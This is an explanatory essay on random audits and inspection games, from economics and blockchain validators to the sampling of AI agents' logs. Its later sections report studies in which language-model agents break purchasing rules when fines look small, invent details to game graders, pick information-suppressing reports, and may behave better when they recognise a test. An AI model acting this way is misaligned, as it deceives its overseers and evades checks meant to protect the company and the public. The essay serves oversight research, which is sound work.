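In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend published a model of what he called costly state verification. A manager runs a business with an investor's money and sees what it earns, but the investor has to pay to find out. If the investor never checked, the manager would claim a bad year every year. Townsend looked for the contract that prevents this with the least checking. If the decision to check can't be random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The investor checks whenever the manager claims to be unable to pay the agreed amount, and never otherwise.

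Random checks can be much cheaper. Suppose a company uses an outside firm, whose agent sells the company's used equipment. The sales bring in $3,000 in 60% of weeks and $2,000 in the rest, and the firm hands over the amount it reports. The company can check a week's log for $100. It never needs to check a report of $3,000, because the firm gains nothing by overstating its sales. When the firm reports $2,000, it may be keeping another $1,000. How often the company has to check these reports depends on the penalty for lying.

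| Penalty, on top of returning the $1,000 | Share of $2,000 reports to check | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $40 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $20 |
| $19,000 | 5% | $2 |

The top row shows the fixed rule. A firm that is certain to be caught gains nothing from lying even without a penalty, so a fixed rule does not use the penalty. If the company ignored the reports and checked 5% of all weeks, it would pay $5 a week instead of $2.

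Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) worked out the best rules for random audits in more general models. In Border and Sobel's model, the chance of an audit falls as the reported amount rises. For example, if the equipment could also sell for $2,500, a report of that amount would hide at most $500, and with the $19,000 penalty the company would have to check only 2.6% of such reports.

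Both pairs of economists also found that the auditor should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. The reward offsets a charge on low reports, which makes lying less profitable. With a $1,000 penalty, the company could charge the firm $200 for each report of $2,000 and pay it $450 whenever a check confirms the report. A successful lie then gains only $800, so the company needs to check only 44% of low reports instead of 50% (if the $200 counts towards the penalty when a lie is caught). An honest firm breaks even on average, though it needs enough cash to pay the charge in bad weeks.

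Under all these rules, the firm tells the truth, so checking a report of $2,000 costs the company $100 and only confirms what it already knows. The company would do best to announce checks and then skip them, but a firm that expects this will start lying.

### When nothing binds the auditor

Without a binding audit policy, the situation is what game theorists call an inspection game. Take the purchasing agent from the previous section. The firm that operates it can accept a $1,000 kickback and faces a $19,000 penalty if caught, which goes to the state. Suppose that each kickback costs the company $1,000 in inflated prices, which it recovers if it catches the firm, and that each check costs $10. The company chooses whether to check and the firm chooses whether to take the kickback, each without seeing the other's choice.

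| | Firm stays honest | Firm takes the kickback |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | Company −$10, firm $0 | Company −$10, firm −$19,000 |
| Company doesn't check | Company $0, firm $0 | Company −$1,000, firm +$1,000 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm is always honest, the company stops checking, and then the firm takes kickbacks. The company then starts checking again, and the firm returns to honesty. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The firm is indifferent when the company checks 5% of orders, the deterrence threshold. The company is indifferent when the $10 cost of a check equals the average amount it recovers. If v is the probability that the firm takes the kickback, then 10 = 1,000v, so v is 1%. In general, v = c/D, where c is the cost of a check and D is the loss that a successful check recovers.

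If the state doubles the penalty to about $39,000, the company checks only 2.5% of orders, because the firm's payoffs determine how often the company checks. The firm takes just as many kickbacks as before, and slightly more of them succeed because the company checks less often. Halving the cost of a check halves the number of kickbacks, because the company's payoffs determine how often the firm cheats.

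A heavier penalty does reduce violations if the auditor receives it. If the company received the $19,000 penalty, a successful check would be worth $20,000, and v would fall to 0.05%. Doubling the penalty would then roughly halve v. But a company that keeps the fines also gains from false accusations, so this arrangement is safer when outsiders can verify the evidence, for example by replaying a tamper-evident log.

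### What the auditor gains by keeping its word

Suppose the agent places 100 orders a week and each is a separate game of this kind. Without a binding policy, the company makes an average of five checks a week, which cost $50, and loses $950 to undetected kickbacks. If the company could bind itself to checking slightly more than 5% of orders, the firm would stay honest and the company would spend only about $50. This policy would prevent the $950 weekly loss with almost the same amount of checking, because the firm would know that clean results won't lead the company to check less.

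*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, calls an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it a leader. The role suits the inspector better than the other side, because nobody can openly announce a plan to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) points out that an inspector can use a roulette wheel or similar device, with odds that others can verify, to decide whether to check. It also proves that the inspector should commit to the same checking probability as in the game without commitment.

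In 1962 Melvin Dresher, working on arms control, was the first to study how to use a limited number of inspections over several periods. Suppose an inspector has one inspection for three weeks, and the penalty equals the gain from one violation. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in week one with probability 25%, in week two with 25% and in week three with 50%. The other side complies until it has seen the inspection, then violates in every remaining week, or 0.75 times on average. An auditor who draws the sample after the log is complete avoids this, because the firm can no longer react to the draw. The problem returns if the firm can tell that the auditor's yearly budget ran out in October.

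A long relationship can partly replace a formal commitment to keep checking. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a firm whose compliance can lapse at random times and an inspector who can verify it only through costly inspections. The inspector achieves the most compliance by inspecting at regular intervals and suspending inspections while the firm admits that it isn't complying. Skipped checks are harder to spot when checks are random. At a 5% rate, a firm would see no check on 50 consecutive orders about 8% of the time even if the auditor kept its word, so such a gap is weak evidence of skipped checks unless the sample comes from a public beacon.

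### Doubts about the equilibrium

There are good reasons not to take the predicted rates of 5% and 1% literally. In equilibrium, each side does equally well whatever probability it chooses, so neither has a reason to choose exactly those. Each must also know the other's payoffs, and the company needs to know the firm's current rate of cheating, which is hard to learn from so few checks. At five checks a week, the company makes 260 a year. If the firm takes a kickback on 1% of orders, there's a 7% chance that the whole year's checks find nothing, and if it takes one on 0.5%, the chance is 27%. After a clean year, the company therefore can't say with much confidence whether another year of checking would pay for itself.

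The company also takes time to adjust how much it checks. If the penalty doubles while the company still checks 5% of orders, each kickback costs the firm $1,000 on average, so the firm stops. Violations return only after the company reacts to the clean results by checking less. If a contract or habit keeps the rate at 5%, the heavier penalty does reduce violations. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) drops the assumption that both players are equally calculating. Its single inspector has a long horizon and faces a population of would-be criminals who are short-sighted and only partly rational, so the inspector has to steer their behaviour over time.

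Some people also check because they think they should. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) applies the inspection game to computers that check each other's work. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their equilibrium suggests, because some participants are altruistic and others care about their reputation. The equilibrium is more useful as a warning about what happens when an auditor responds only to money than as a prediction of how real auditors behave.

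### Computers that stop checking

A blockchain is a record that many independent computers, called nodes, maintain together. Blockchains are an unusually clear example of this problem because their designers can't rely on professional duty to keep nodes checking. Loi Luu and colleagues described the problem in 2015 and called it the verifier's dilemma. Nodes earned money by adding new blocks of transactions and were also supposed to verify the blocks that others added. Verification earned nothing and took time away from the race to add the next block, so a node that cared only about income would skip it.

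The dilemma is sharper in optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside a main blockchain to save costs. A node called the asserter posts a claim about the result, which the main chain accepts unless another node, called a validator, disputes it within a set period, usually one week. One honest validator is enough to stop a false claim. But Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, notes that if there are never any errors, validators earn no rewards and have no reason to check. The two largest optimistic rollups, Base and Arbitrum, let anyone be a validator, but disputing a claim on Arbitrum requires a deposit of at least 3,600 ether, a cryptocurrency.

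Mamageishvili and Felten give an example in which checking a claim costs $1 and a successful fraud would steal $1 billion. An asserter caught making a false claim loses a $1 million deposit to the validator who exposes it, and a validator who lets a false claim pass loses a $100,000 stake. In equilibrium with one validator, the validator checks 99.9% of claims and the asserter lies about once in 1.1 million claims, so a fraud succeeds about once in a billion claims.

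Raising the asserter's deposit makes the validator check less often, even though the validator would receive the larger deposit. The asserter lies less, so a check is less likely to find anything. In this example, the drop in checking slightly outweighs the drop in lying until the deposit reaches $10 million, so a moderate increase makes successful fraud a little more likely.

Adding validators doesn't help either. With 12 of them, each checks only about 44% of claims, because it can leave the work to the others and would have to share any reward. The chance that at least one checks stays at 99.9%, but the asserter lies almost six times as often, so fraud also succeeds almost six times as often. (The paper's text gives a much higher failure rate, apparently because it multiplies the chance of a lie by the chance that someone checks instead of the chance that nobody does.)

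Outside bounty hunters would be of little use when one validator already has a stake. An outsider would earn money only when the asserter lies and the validator also fails to check. Even if the outsider then received both the asserter's deposit and the validator's stake, a check that costs $1 would earn it about a tenth of a cent on average.

### Planting errors

One remedy is to ensure there is always something to find. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes how Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation, has nodes occasionally post a wrong result so that others can earn a reward by catching it. An asserter wouldn't post false claims voluntarily, since it would lose its deposit each time. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore suggest that the system's designer could post them.

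In their example, one planted error in 1.1 million claims would make checking worthwhile. If the asserter posts a claim every hour, that is one error every 125 years, and few people would keep working for a payment they will probably never see. With a reward of $1,000, the designer would need to plant one error in 1,000 claims, or about nine a year. If ten validators all check and share the reward, the designer would need ten times as many errors or a reward of $10,000.

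Every planted error delays the system until someone corrects it, and the system needs a way to cancel any that nobody catches. The person who plants the errors can also tell a friend where they are. If one party controls both the asserter and the validator, it can pay its own deposit to itself, so in practice the rules destroy part of the deposit instead of giving all of it to the validator. Validators may also learn to recognise planted errors and look for nothing else.

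The faults a company plants to estimate a reviewer's recognition rate can also reveal skipped work. Suppose a reviewer receives 50 segments a week, one of which contains a planted fault. Over 50 weeks, a reviewer who reads everything and recognises 80% of faults will find about 40 of the planted ones, while an equally skilled reviewer who skips half the segments will find about 20. Inserting a fault into a finished tamper-evident log breaks the hash chain, so the company has to plant it before the log closes, or have someone else verify the hashes and give the reviewer only the text.

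### Questions that require the work

Another remedy is to pay validators for checking even when the claim is true, but ask them for something they can know only by doing the computation. Mamageishvili and Felten describe one such challenge.

1. The asserter picks a secret random number and publishes a value derived from it, together with the inputs to the computation.
2. The validator combines the published value with its own private key. This gives it a secret that only it and the asserter can compute.
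3. The validator runs the computation and hashes the shared secret together with the result. If the hash is below a set threshold, the validator has to post a short message. Otherwise it must stay silent.
4. After the deadline, the asserter reveals the result. If the validator posted when it shouldn't have, or stayed silent when it should have posted, the asserter can publish its random number to prove this. A program on the blockchain then confiscates the validator's stake, gives half to the asserter and destroys the rest.

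A validator that hasn't done the computation can't tell whether it should answer. It can't copy another validator's behaviour either, because each validator has a different shared secret and so a different hash.

Let C be the cost of checking a claim, a the probability that a validator has to answer, m the cost of posting the message, w the payment for a correct answer and S the stake. A validator that checks earns a(w−m) − C on average, and one that never checks or answers loses aS. Checking is better if

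a > C / (w − m + S).

If a check costs $1 and the stake is $100,000, requiring an answer to about one claim in 100,000 is enough to keep the validator checking. But the validator must also earn enough to take part. If it could earn 5% a year on its $100,000 elsewhere and a claim arrives every hour, the system has to pay it about $13,800 a year, $8,800 for the checks and $5,000 for tying up the money.

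Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that the cheapest design has no stake and pays a very large amount very rarely, which brings the average payment down to almost exactly the cost of checking. Their calculation leaves out a validator that skips the work and answers every time. Without a stake, it would collect every payment and never lose anything. A small stake solves this because blind answers are almost always wrong. If the asserter always reports these wrong answers, losing about $1 for each removes the advantage over doing a $1 check.

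A validator can also pass the challenge without doing the work, by getting the result from a friendly asserter or buying it from another validator. And a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the validator would dispute a false claim. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) objects that the scheme offers only probabilistic security and requires changes to the rollup. *Looking for Attention* (2025) accepts such changes and adds random challenges for individual validators to the step where the asserter posts its claim. Validators who answer wrongly or late pay a penalty.

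### Publishing proof of the work

*Proof of Diligence* also proposes a scheme in which nodes publish evidence that they ran the computation. A node condenses the new state and the execution trace (a list of intermediate values from the run) into two short hashes, and combines these with its private key in a lottery. If it wins, it publishes the proof and gets paid. But a node that obtains the correct hashes from someone else can produce the same proof without running anything. The scheme relies on penalties and a reward for whistleblowers to discourage independent nodes from selling the hashes.

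These incentives don't stop one operator from registering many nodes, running the computation once and entering the lottery under every name. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, analyse this problem. Most of them work at Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. If the total reward doesn't fall as more identities join, they find that the largest number of independent operators, A, that can each be content with a single identity satisfies

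A ≤ 1 + 2d/c,

where c is now the cost of running a node and d the cost of each additional identity. When d is small, an existing operator can claim more of the reward by inventing another identity than a newcomer can by setting up another node.

In *Proof of Diligence*, d is a small constant that the designer can't raise. A newer scheme, TRACE, makes each identity prove that it knows the whole trace, and the work for this depends on the identity's own key. Designers can therefore raise d by making the trace longer. For Arbitrum, Anchuri and colleagues measured a cost of $0.91 an hour per identity with a trace of about a million values. A trace of that length supports at most two independent operators, and one 16 times as long supports at most 29.

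That independence is expensive because an honest node's work grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Each of the 29 operators would spend roughly $15 an hour on proofs, while the paper's figures imply that running the node costs only about $1. Most of the money would pay for work whose only purpose is to make extra identities costly. The alternative is to shrink the total reward once the number of identities passes a target. This supports 30 operators at the original $0.91, but someone who registers many identities could then reduce everyone else's income. Neither scheme makes it cryptographically impossible to buy the trace from another operator. TRACE's defence is that sending so much data would cost more than the buyer could expect to win.

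*EigenAI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which outside operators run models and deposit money that they lose if they cheat. A few randomly chosen nodes can rerun a published output as a "light audit", which carries no penalty. If someone formally disputes an output, a larger committee reruns it. If the results don't match, the operator loses its deposit, and part of it goes to the challenger and the committee. The paper argues that cheating loses money on average for any reasonable probability of a challenge. But that probability depends on whether anyone keeps checking, and challengers earn nothing from the deposits while operators are honest. Light audits could provide steady checks, but the paper says only that small bounties from usage fees may pay for them.

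An auditor who replays log segments could publish proof of the work too, such as a hash of the system's state halfway through each segment, which the log doesn't contain. The operator knows this value and could pass it to the auditor, so the proof is only as reliable as the auditor's independence from the operator. A person who reads an agent's reasoning has no such value to publish, but the company can have someone else repeat a few of the reviews. If a reviewer saves $10 by skipping a segment and would lose $990 of future work when caught, repeating 1% of reviews is enough to deter skipping, provided the second reader can reliably tell a skipped segment from an honest oversight. For a reviewer who checks 50 segments a week, that means one repeated review every two weeks.

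## Do random audits change behaviour in practice?

Even if an auditor carries out every promised check, audits deter nobody unless the audited parties react to the risk. To test whether people do, governments have chosen at random which villages, taxpayers, towns or factories to audit. Researchers have only recently started to study whether AI agents react, and their experiments are much smaller.

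### How people respond to a higher audit risk

One of the most careful tests took place in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of $8,800. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, raised the chance to 100% in 283 randomly chosen villages, which learned of the audit after winning the grant but before building began.

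Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft. Villagers weren't told about the engineers' survey until it began, so they couldn't prepare for it. On average, the villages had reported spending about 24% more than the engineers could account for. Guaranteeing an audit reduced this gap by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28% to just under 20%.

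The experiment compared only 4% and 100% audit rates, so it can't show how much of the effect a 20% rate would have had. A Brazilian experiment tested a smaller change. The federal government there chooses municipalities by lottery and audits how they spent federal money. *Audit risk and rent extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) reports that temporarily raising the annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points reduced the share of audited money involved in procurement corruption by about 10 percentage points. The share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points.

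However, these figures come from the audits themselves, and officials who expected an audit may have stolen less or hidden their theft better. Olken avoided this ambiguity by digging up the roads. An auditor of activity logs faces the same ambiguity when findings drop after the sampling rate increases.

In Denmark, the tax authorities used letters to change only what people believed about their risk of an audit. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) followed over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters affected how much self-reported income people declared, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. This difference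 suggests that the letters did more than remind honest people of income they had forgotten, since a reminder should work equally well whatever probability it mentions.

### Checks without consequences

The least encouraging result comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator agreed to inspect a random group of factories as often as the rules required. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The extra inspections more than doubled a plant's chances of being visited and of being cited for breaking pollution standards. But in their paper of the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found a weaker effect on the more important outcomes.

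Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator largely reserving costly penalties for extreme polluters. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and the ones it expects to be dirtiest perhaps ten times. The random inspections reached fewer of these dirtier plants, so the average extra inspection cost plants only about half as much as a normal one. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This factor of three is less certain than the number of visits and citations because the simulations depend on an economic model of how plants and the regulator behave.

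The penalty R for an ordinary polluter in Gujarat was close to zero, and with a penalty that low, no sampling rate reaches the deterrence threshold. A company that diligently samples its agents' logs but doesn't act on the findings would have the same problem.

Olken's audits also carried a light penalty. Prosecutions were rare, and officials mainly had to fear that the auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting. The village might also miss out on future projects. Most findings concerned faulty procedures and didn't prove theft. Olken thinks this may help explain why almost a fifth of the money still went missing even though an audit was certain.

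These field experiments changed the number or the threat of audits but not the penalties, so they can't test Becker's claim that a higher chance of punishment and a heavier penalty are interchangeable. They show that misconduct falls considerably, but doesn't end, when detection is certain and the penalty is mild, and that more detection achieves little if a serious penalty rarely follows.

### After an audit

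Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit in Brazil reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. Corruption fell even though, in a fair lottery, a past audit doesn't affect the odds of another. A mayor who already knew the odds and the penalties would therefore have no reason to change after an audit, and one who thought a second audit was less likely might even steal more. The 8% is a relative change, so the effect is much smaller than in Indonesia, where a drop of eight percentage points was a relative drop of nearly 30%.

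The lottery made this comparison possible because it selected some places more than once. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary of the study, reports 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so at least 292 were repeat audits. Avis and colleagues estimated a model of politicians' decisions and attribute most of the reduction to politicians perceiving a greater threat of consequences other than losing votes. Presumably the mayors learned from the first audit that the consequences were real. As in the other Brazilian experiment, some may instead have learned what auditors look for.

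Olken used this kind of learning by having the agency audit one village in each selected subdistrict during construction, to convince the other villages that the threat of an audit was real.

### Misconduct that moves elsewhere

In Indonesian villages that expected an audit, the families of project officials received more of the paid jobs. Olken calls this suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. An auditor can compare the payroll with the work done, but can't tell from the accounts whether an official's nephew got a job ahead of someone who needed it more.

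Audits can also improve one kind of behaviour without improving others. Zamboni and Litschig found less corruption in procurement when the risk of an audit was higher, but no evidence that the higher risk improved health services or made officials follow the eligibility rules for cash transfers. Audit risk can also discourage useful work. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, finds that Brazilian mayors who face a higher probability of an audit request less money for infrastructure, which leaves less to steal but probably also means that fewer roads are built.

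In Denmark, people hid income mainly where nobody else reported it. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the authorities, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report 95% of all income, so these rates imply that people hid about 2% of their income overall, and that nearly nine tenths of the hidden income was of the kind that only the taxpayer reports. The researchers concluded that evasion is low mostly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and not because people are reluctant to cheat, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*.

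The Danish figures suggest that automatically matching an AI agent's log with bank statements and invoices could prevent a lot of misconduct before anyone draws a sample. They also suggest that the remaining misconduct would be in actions recorded only in the agent's own log or not at all.

### Deterring the company

Corrupt officials and tax evaders risk being punished themselves. An AI agent has no money to lose, so the company that runs it (or perhaps, by contract, the model's developer) would pay any fine for its actions. The company can respond by choosing a different model, changing the agent's instructions or adding controls.

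In one experiment on purchasing agents, compliance depended heavily on which model the company used. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as an office assistant recommending a printer toner supplier to an employee. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. The assistant's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation for purchases over $1,000. Across different rule wordings and enforcement levels, the least compliant model recommended a certified supplier in 43.5% of cases and the most compliant in 89.5%.

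If a company makes 1,000 such purchases, switching from the most to the least compliant model adds 460 violations and saves about $1.1 million. With a 5% chance of an audit and a fine of $7,200 per violation, the additional violations would cost about $166,000 in fines on average. The company would profit from the switch even if nobody there ordered a violation. Removing that profit would require a fine of at least $48,000 per violation, applied whether or not anyone intended the agent to break the rule.

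A large enough fine gives the company a reason to compare models before deploying them. It can't rely on published test scores to do this, because Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training methods predicted which models would comply. Better instructions also help, but how much depends on the model. The researchers added a sentence telling the agent to follow all laws whatever a user requested, then had employees pressure it in nine ways to ignore the regulation. With low or no stated enforcement, the sentence raised average compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash.

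### Telling the agent about audits

Okamoto and colleagues also told the agents about random audits, but described the chance of one in words instead of numbers. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible". The medium fine was $4,800, with an audit "possible", and the large fine was $7,200, with an audit "likely". For their own analysis, the researchers took these phrases to mean chances of about 20%, 50% and 80%, so the expected fines were $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Using the cheap supplier saved $2,400, so a company that cared only about money would break the rule when the fine was small, be indifferent when it was medium and comply when it was large.

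Most agents complied when no fine was mentioned, even though the expected penalty was zero as far as they knew. Mentioning a small fine often made them comply less. The table shows the share of recommendations that followed the rule, for the six models with figures for both wordings. In the first wording, the state "requires" certified suppliers, and in the second it has only enacted a regulation that covers such purchases.

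| Model | Requirement, no fine mentioned | Requirement, small fine | Regulation mentioned, no fine | Regulation mentioned, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

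Each figure comes from at most 25 runs and has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a drop from 100% to 93% may be chance. Gemini's drop from 100% to 34% is far too large to be chance. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, Gemini's figure returned to 100%.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres that began fining parents for picking up their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. A simpler explanation for the agents is that they may assume ordinary enforcement when they read only that the state requires something, but infer that enforcement is weak when they also read about the small fine. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It also can't show whether agents care more about the chance of an audit or the size of the fine, because both rose together.

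Other information changed the agents' behaviour as much as the official odds did. When the employee mentioned that another office had just paid a $4,800 fine, Grok's compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. The mayors similarly became more careful after an audit, but a language model normally has no record of an earlier audit unless someone includes it in the model's instructions or training data.

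The agents also didn't seem to calculate very carefully. In one variant, a board policy required them to put costs first and accept fines where the expected fine was below the extra price of complying. Five models then complied at most 4% of the time, even with the large fine, which was "likely" and well above the extra price. An urgent deadline had an even stronger effect, reducing compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models when combined with the weaker wording and a small fine.

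Language models respond to audit incentives more reliably when they are shown the expected payoffs than when they have to work them out. In an experiment in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of reports, of which one was truthful and others left information out or exaggerated it. Suppressing information had the highest expected payoff when the audit depended on what the model reported, while the truthful report had the highest when it didn't. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly chose the report with the highest one under both policies. When they had only a description of the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often.

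Simulations with language models give mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model plays the inhabitants of several countries, and rates of theft, assault and prostitution fall as the inhabitants perceive punishment to be more severe. This may only reflect statements in the model's training data that punishment deters people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares agents with humans in a game where players receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Once players could punish each other, human contributions in the final round rose by about twelve tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32. The game is only distantly related to an audit, because players punish each other at will, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents respond to penalties as people do.

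For now, it seems best to tell the company the odds and penalties and to give the agent the rule as a plain requirement. Okamoto and colleagues likewise recommend leaving penalty figures out of the instructions for models that treat fines as a business cost. Ten of the twelve models they studied were open-weight models of the kind companies adapt for themselves, and other models may behave differently.

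In their results, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations. A reviewer who opens the right segment of the log should therefore recognise most violations.

### Penalties during training

Training can include penalties for the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, an automatic grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Graders make mistakes, and models learn to exploit these mistakes, for example by adding confident, made-up details. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether random audits reduce this. Two better graders checked each answer with probability p. Their average score replaced the original one, and the model also received a penalty if the first grader had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance.

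The researchers varied the audit rate and adjusted the fine so that the rate times the fine stayed constant, which means Becker's theory predicts equal deterrence in every case. They then used other models to judge how often the trained model's answers were better than its answers from before this training.

| Audit rate | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
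| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. A tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the share by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). The field experiments did not compare certainty and severity directly in this way. The likely reason for the result is that a rare, enormous fine makes a few answers dominate a training step, so the model learns less from the others. This has little to do with how people weigh risks.

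More audits also make grades more accurate, which could improve the model without any deterrence. To test this, Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers without imposing fines. The model then won 68.0% of comparisons, so better grading explains perhaps a third of the gain at that rate. The models had only one to two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and each condition with fines had only three training runs. The fines were also for overrated answers, which are very different from diverted payments.

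"Deterrence" also means something different here. Training on audited answers changes what the model tends to do, and the change lasts after the audits stop, but the model doesn't read about a penalty and decide against a violation. A company that samples its agents' logs can use the findings similarly if it, or the model's developer, trains the model on them.

Wang and colleagues also found a hint of displacement. In a separate set of runs, they audited only answers on which two graders disagreed by more than a fixed amount. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below that limit, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which have no limit to stay under. The difference could be chance, since its confidence interval just includes zero.

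### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model are much less independent than Indonesian officials, one of whom may steal while the official in the next village stays honest. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of Gemini 3 Flash as purchasing agents, with instructions that require certified suppliers. Judging by the 25 test runs, almost all of them will comply. If someone then adds the sentence about unlikely audits and a small fine, about 660 may break the rule on their next purchase. The copies don't have to communicate, since they all receive the same sentence and respond to it in similar ways.

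Training can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues asked their models about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. Models trained with one grader invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 30% for models trained with another. A habit learned in training is present in every copy of the model.

A random sample easily catches a fault that all the copies share. Such a fault is also easier to repair, because a corrected instruction reaches every copy at once, whereas Brazil's mayors had to learn from their audits one by one. But a shared fault can do a lot of damage before the first audit.

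A reviewer model from the same family as the agents might share their blind spots. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, graders slightly inflated the scores of answers from their own family, by about 0.1 standard deviations, but models didn't learn to exploit these graders any more than unrelated ones. This suggests that using a grader from the same family is less of a problem than feared, though grading answers is different from spotting misconduct in a log.

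### Agents that recognise a test

Nursing homes make more effort as an inspection approaches, and a model may likewise behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Okamoto and colleagues therefore set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat, to see how the agents would behave in real use. The scenario could still look artificial to a model, because it offers a neat choice between five suppliers, with the certified ones at nearly double the price.

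Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never in a task it recognises as a test. A company could run 1,000 recognisable tests and find nothing. A random sample of 44 segments from the log of the agent's real work would have a 99% chance of including at least one violation. The auditor draws the sample after the agent has acted, so the agent could not have known from the task which actions someone would check. Olken's engineers had the same advantage when they arrived unannounced to measure roads the villages had already finished.

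The agent may still know from its instructions or training data that audits exist. As long as every segment has the same chance of selection, that knowledge gives it no reason to treat one task differently from the next. But if the auditor later questions the agent about a selected segment, the agent can recognise the conversation as a test, so its answers are less reliable evidence than the log.

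## Can cheap warning signs direct the checks?

When every segment is equally likely to be selected, most checks fall on routine work. A reviewer may spend the day reading 50 segments in which the agent answers ordinary emails and miss the one in which it changed a supplier's bank details. A simple program could search all 1,000 segments for such changes in seconds. Using warning signs like this to choose segments can greatly raise the chance of detection, but only for faults that produce those signs.

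### Sampling from two groups

Suppose a program scores each segment of the weekly log by how unusual it looks, and the 150 highest-scoring segments form a suspicious group. The auditor draws 40 of the 50 checks at random from this group, then the other ten at random from the 960 segments not yet chosen. Statisticians call such groups strata and the method stratified sampling.

To find the detection probability, let N be the number of segments and H the size of the suspicious group. The auditor makes s₁ checks in the first draw and s₂ in the second. Of the k faulty segments, j are in the suspicious group. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance of missing every fault is

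P(miss) = C(H−j, s₁)/C(H, s₁) × C(N−s₁−k, s₂)/C(N−s₁, s₂).

The first fraction is the share of possible first draws that contain no faulty segment. If the first draw misses, all k faulty segments are still among the remaining N−s₁, and the second fraction is the chance that the second draw misses them too. The detection probability is 1 minus the product of the two fractions. With ten faulty segments, this probability depends heavily on how many of them the program has placed in the suspicious group.

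| Faulty segments in the suspicious group | Chance of detection with 50 checks |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10.0% |
| 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| 2 of 10 | 51.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 81.4% |
| 10 of 10 | 96.4% |

Uniform sampling would give 40.3%, so the signal helps here if it catches at least two of the ten. A useless signal would catch 1.5 on average, because the group contains 15% of all segments.

A segment in the suspicious group has a 27.4% chance of being checked, and any other segment has a 1.04% chance. If the program puts a single fault in the suspicious group with probability c, the chance of detecting it is 0.274c + 0.0104(1−c). This equals the 5% chance under uniform sampling when c = 0.15, so any signal that does better than chance improves the odds of detection. A reliable signal helps a lot with a single fault, since uniform sampling would need 274 checks to reach 27.4%. But if violators make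 their faults look more ordinary than the average segment, the auditor does worse than with no signal.

### Warning signs in training records

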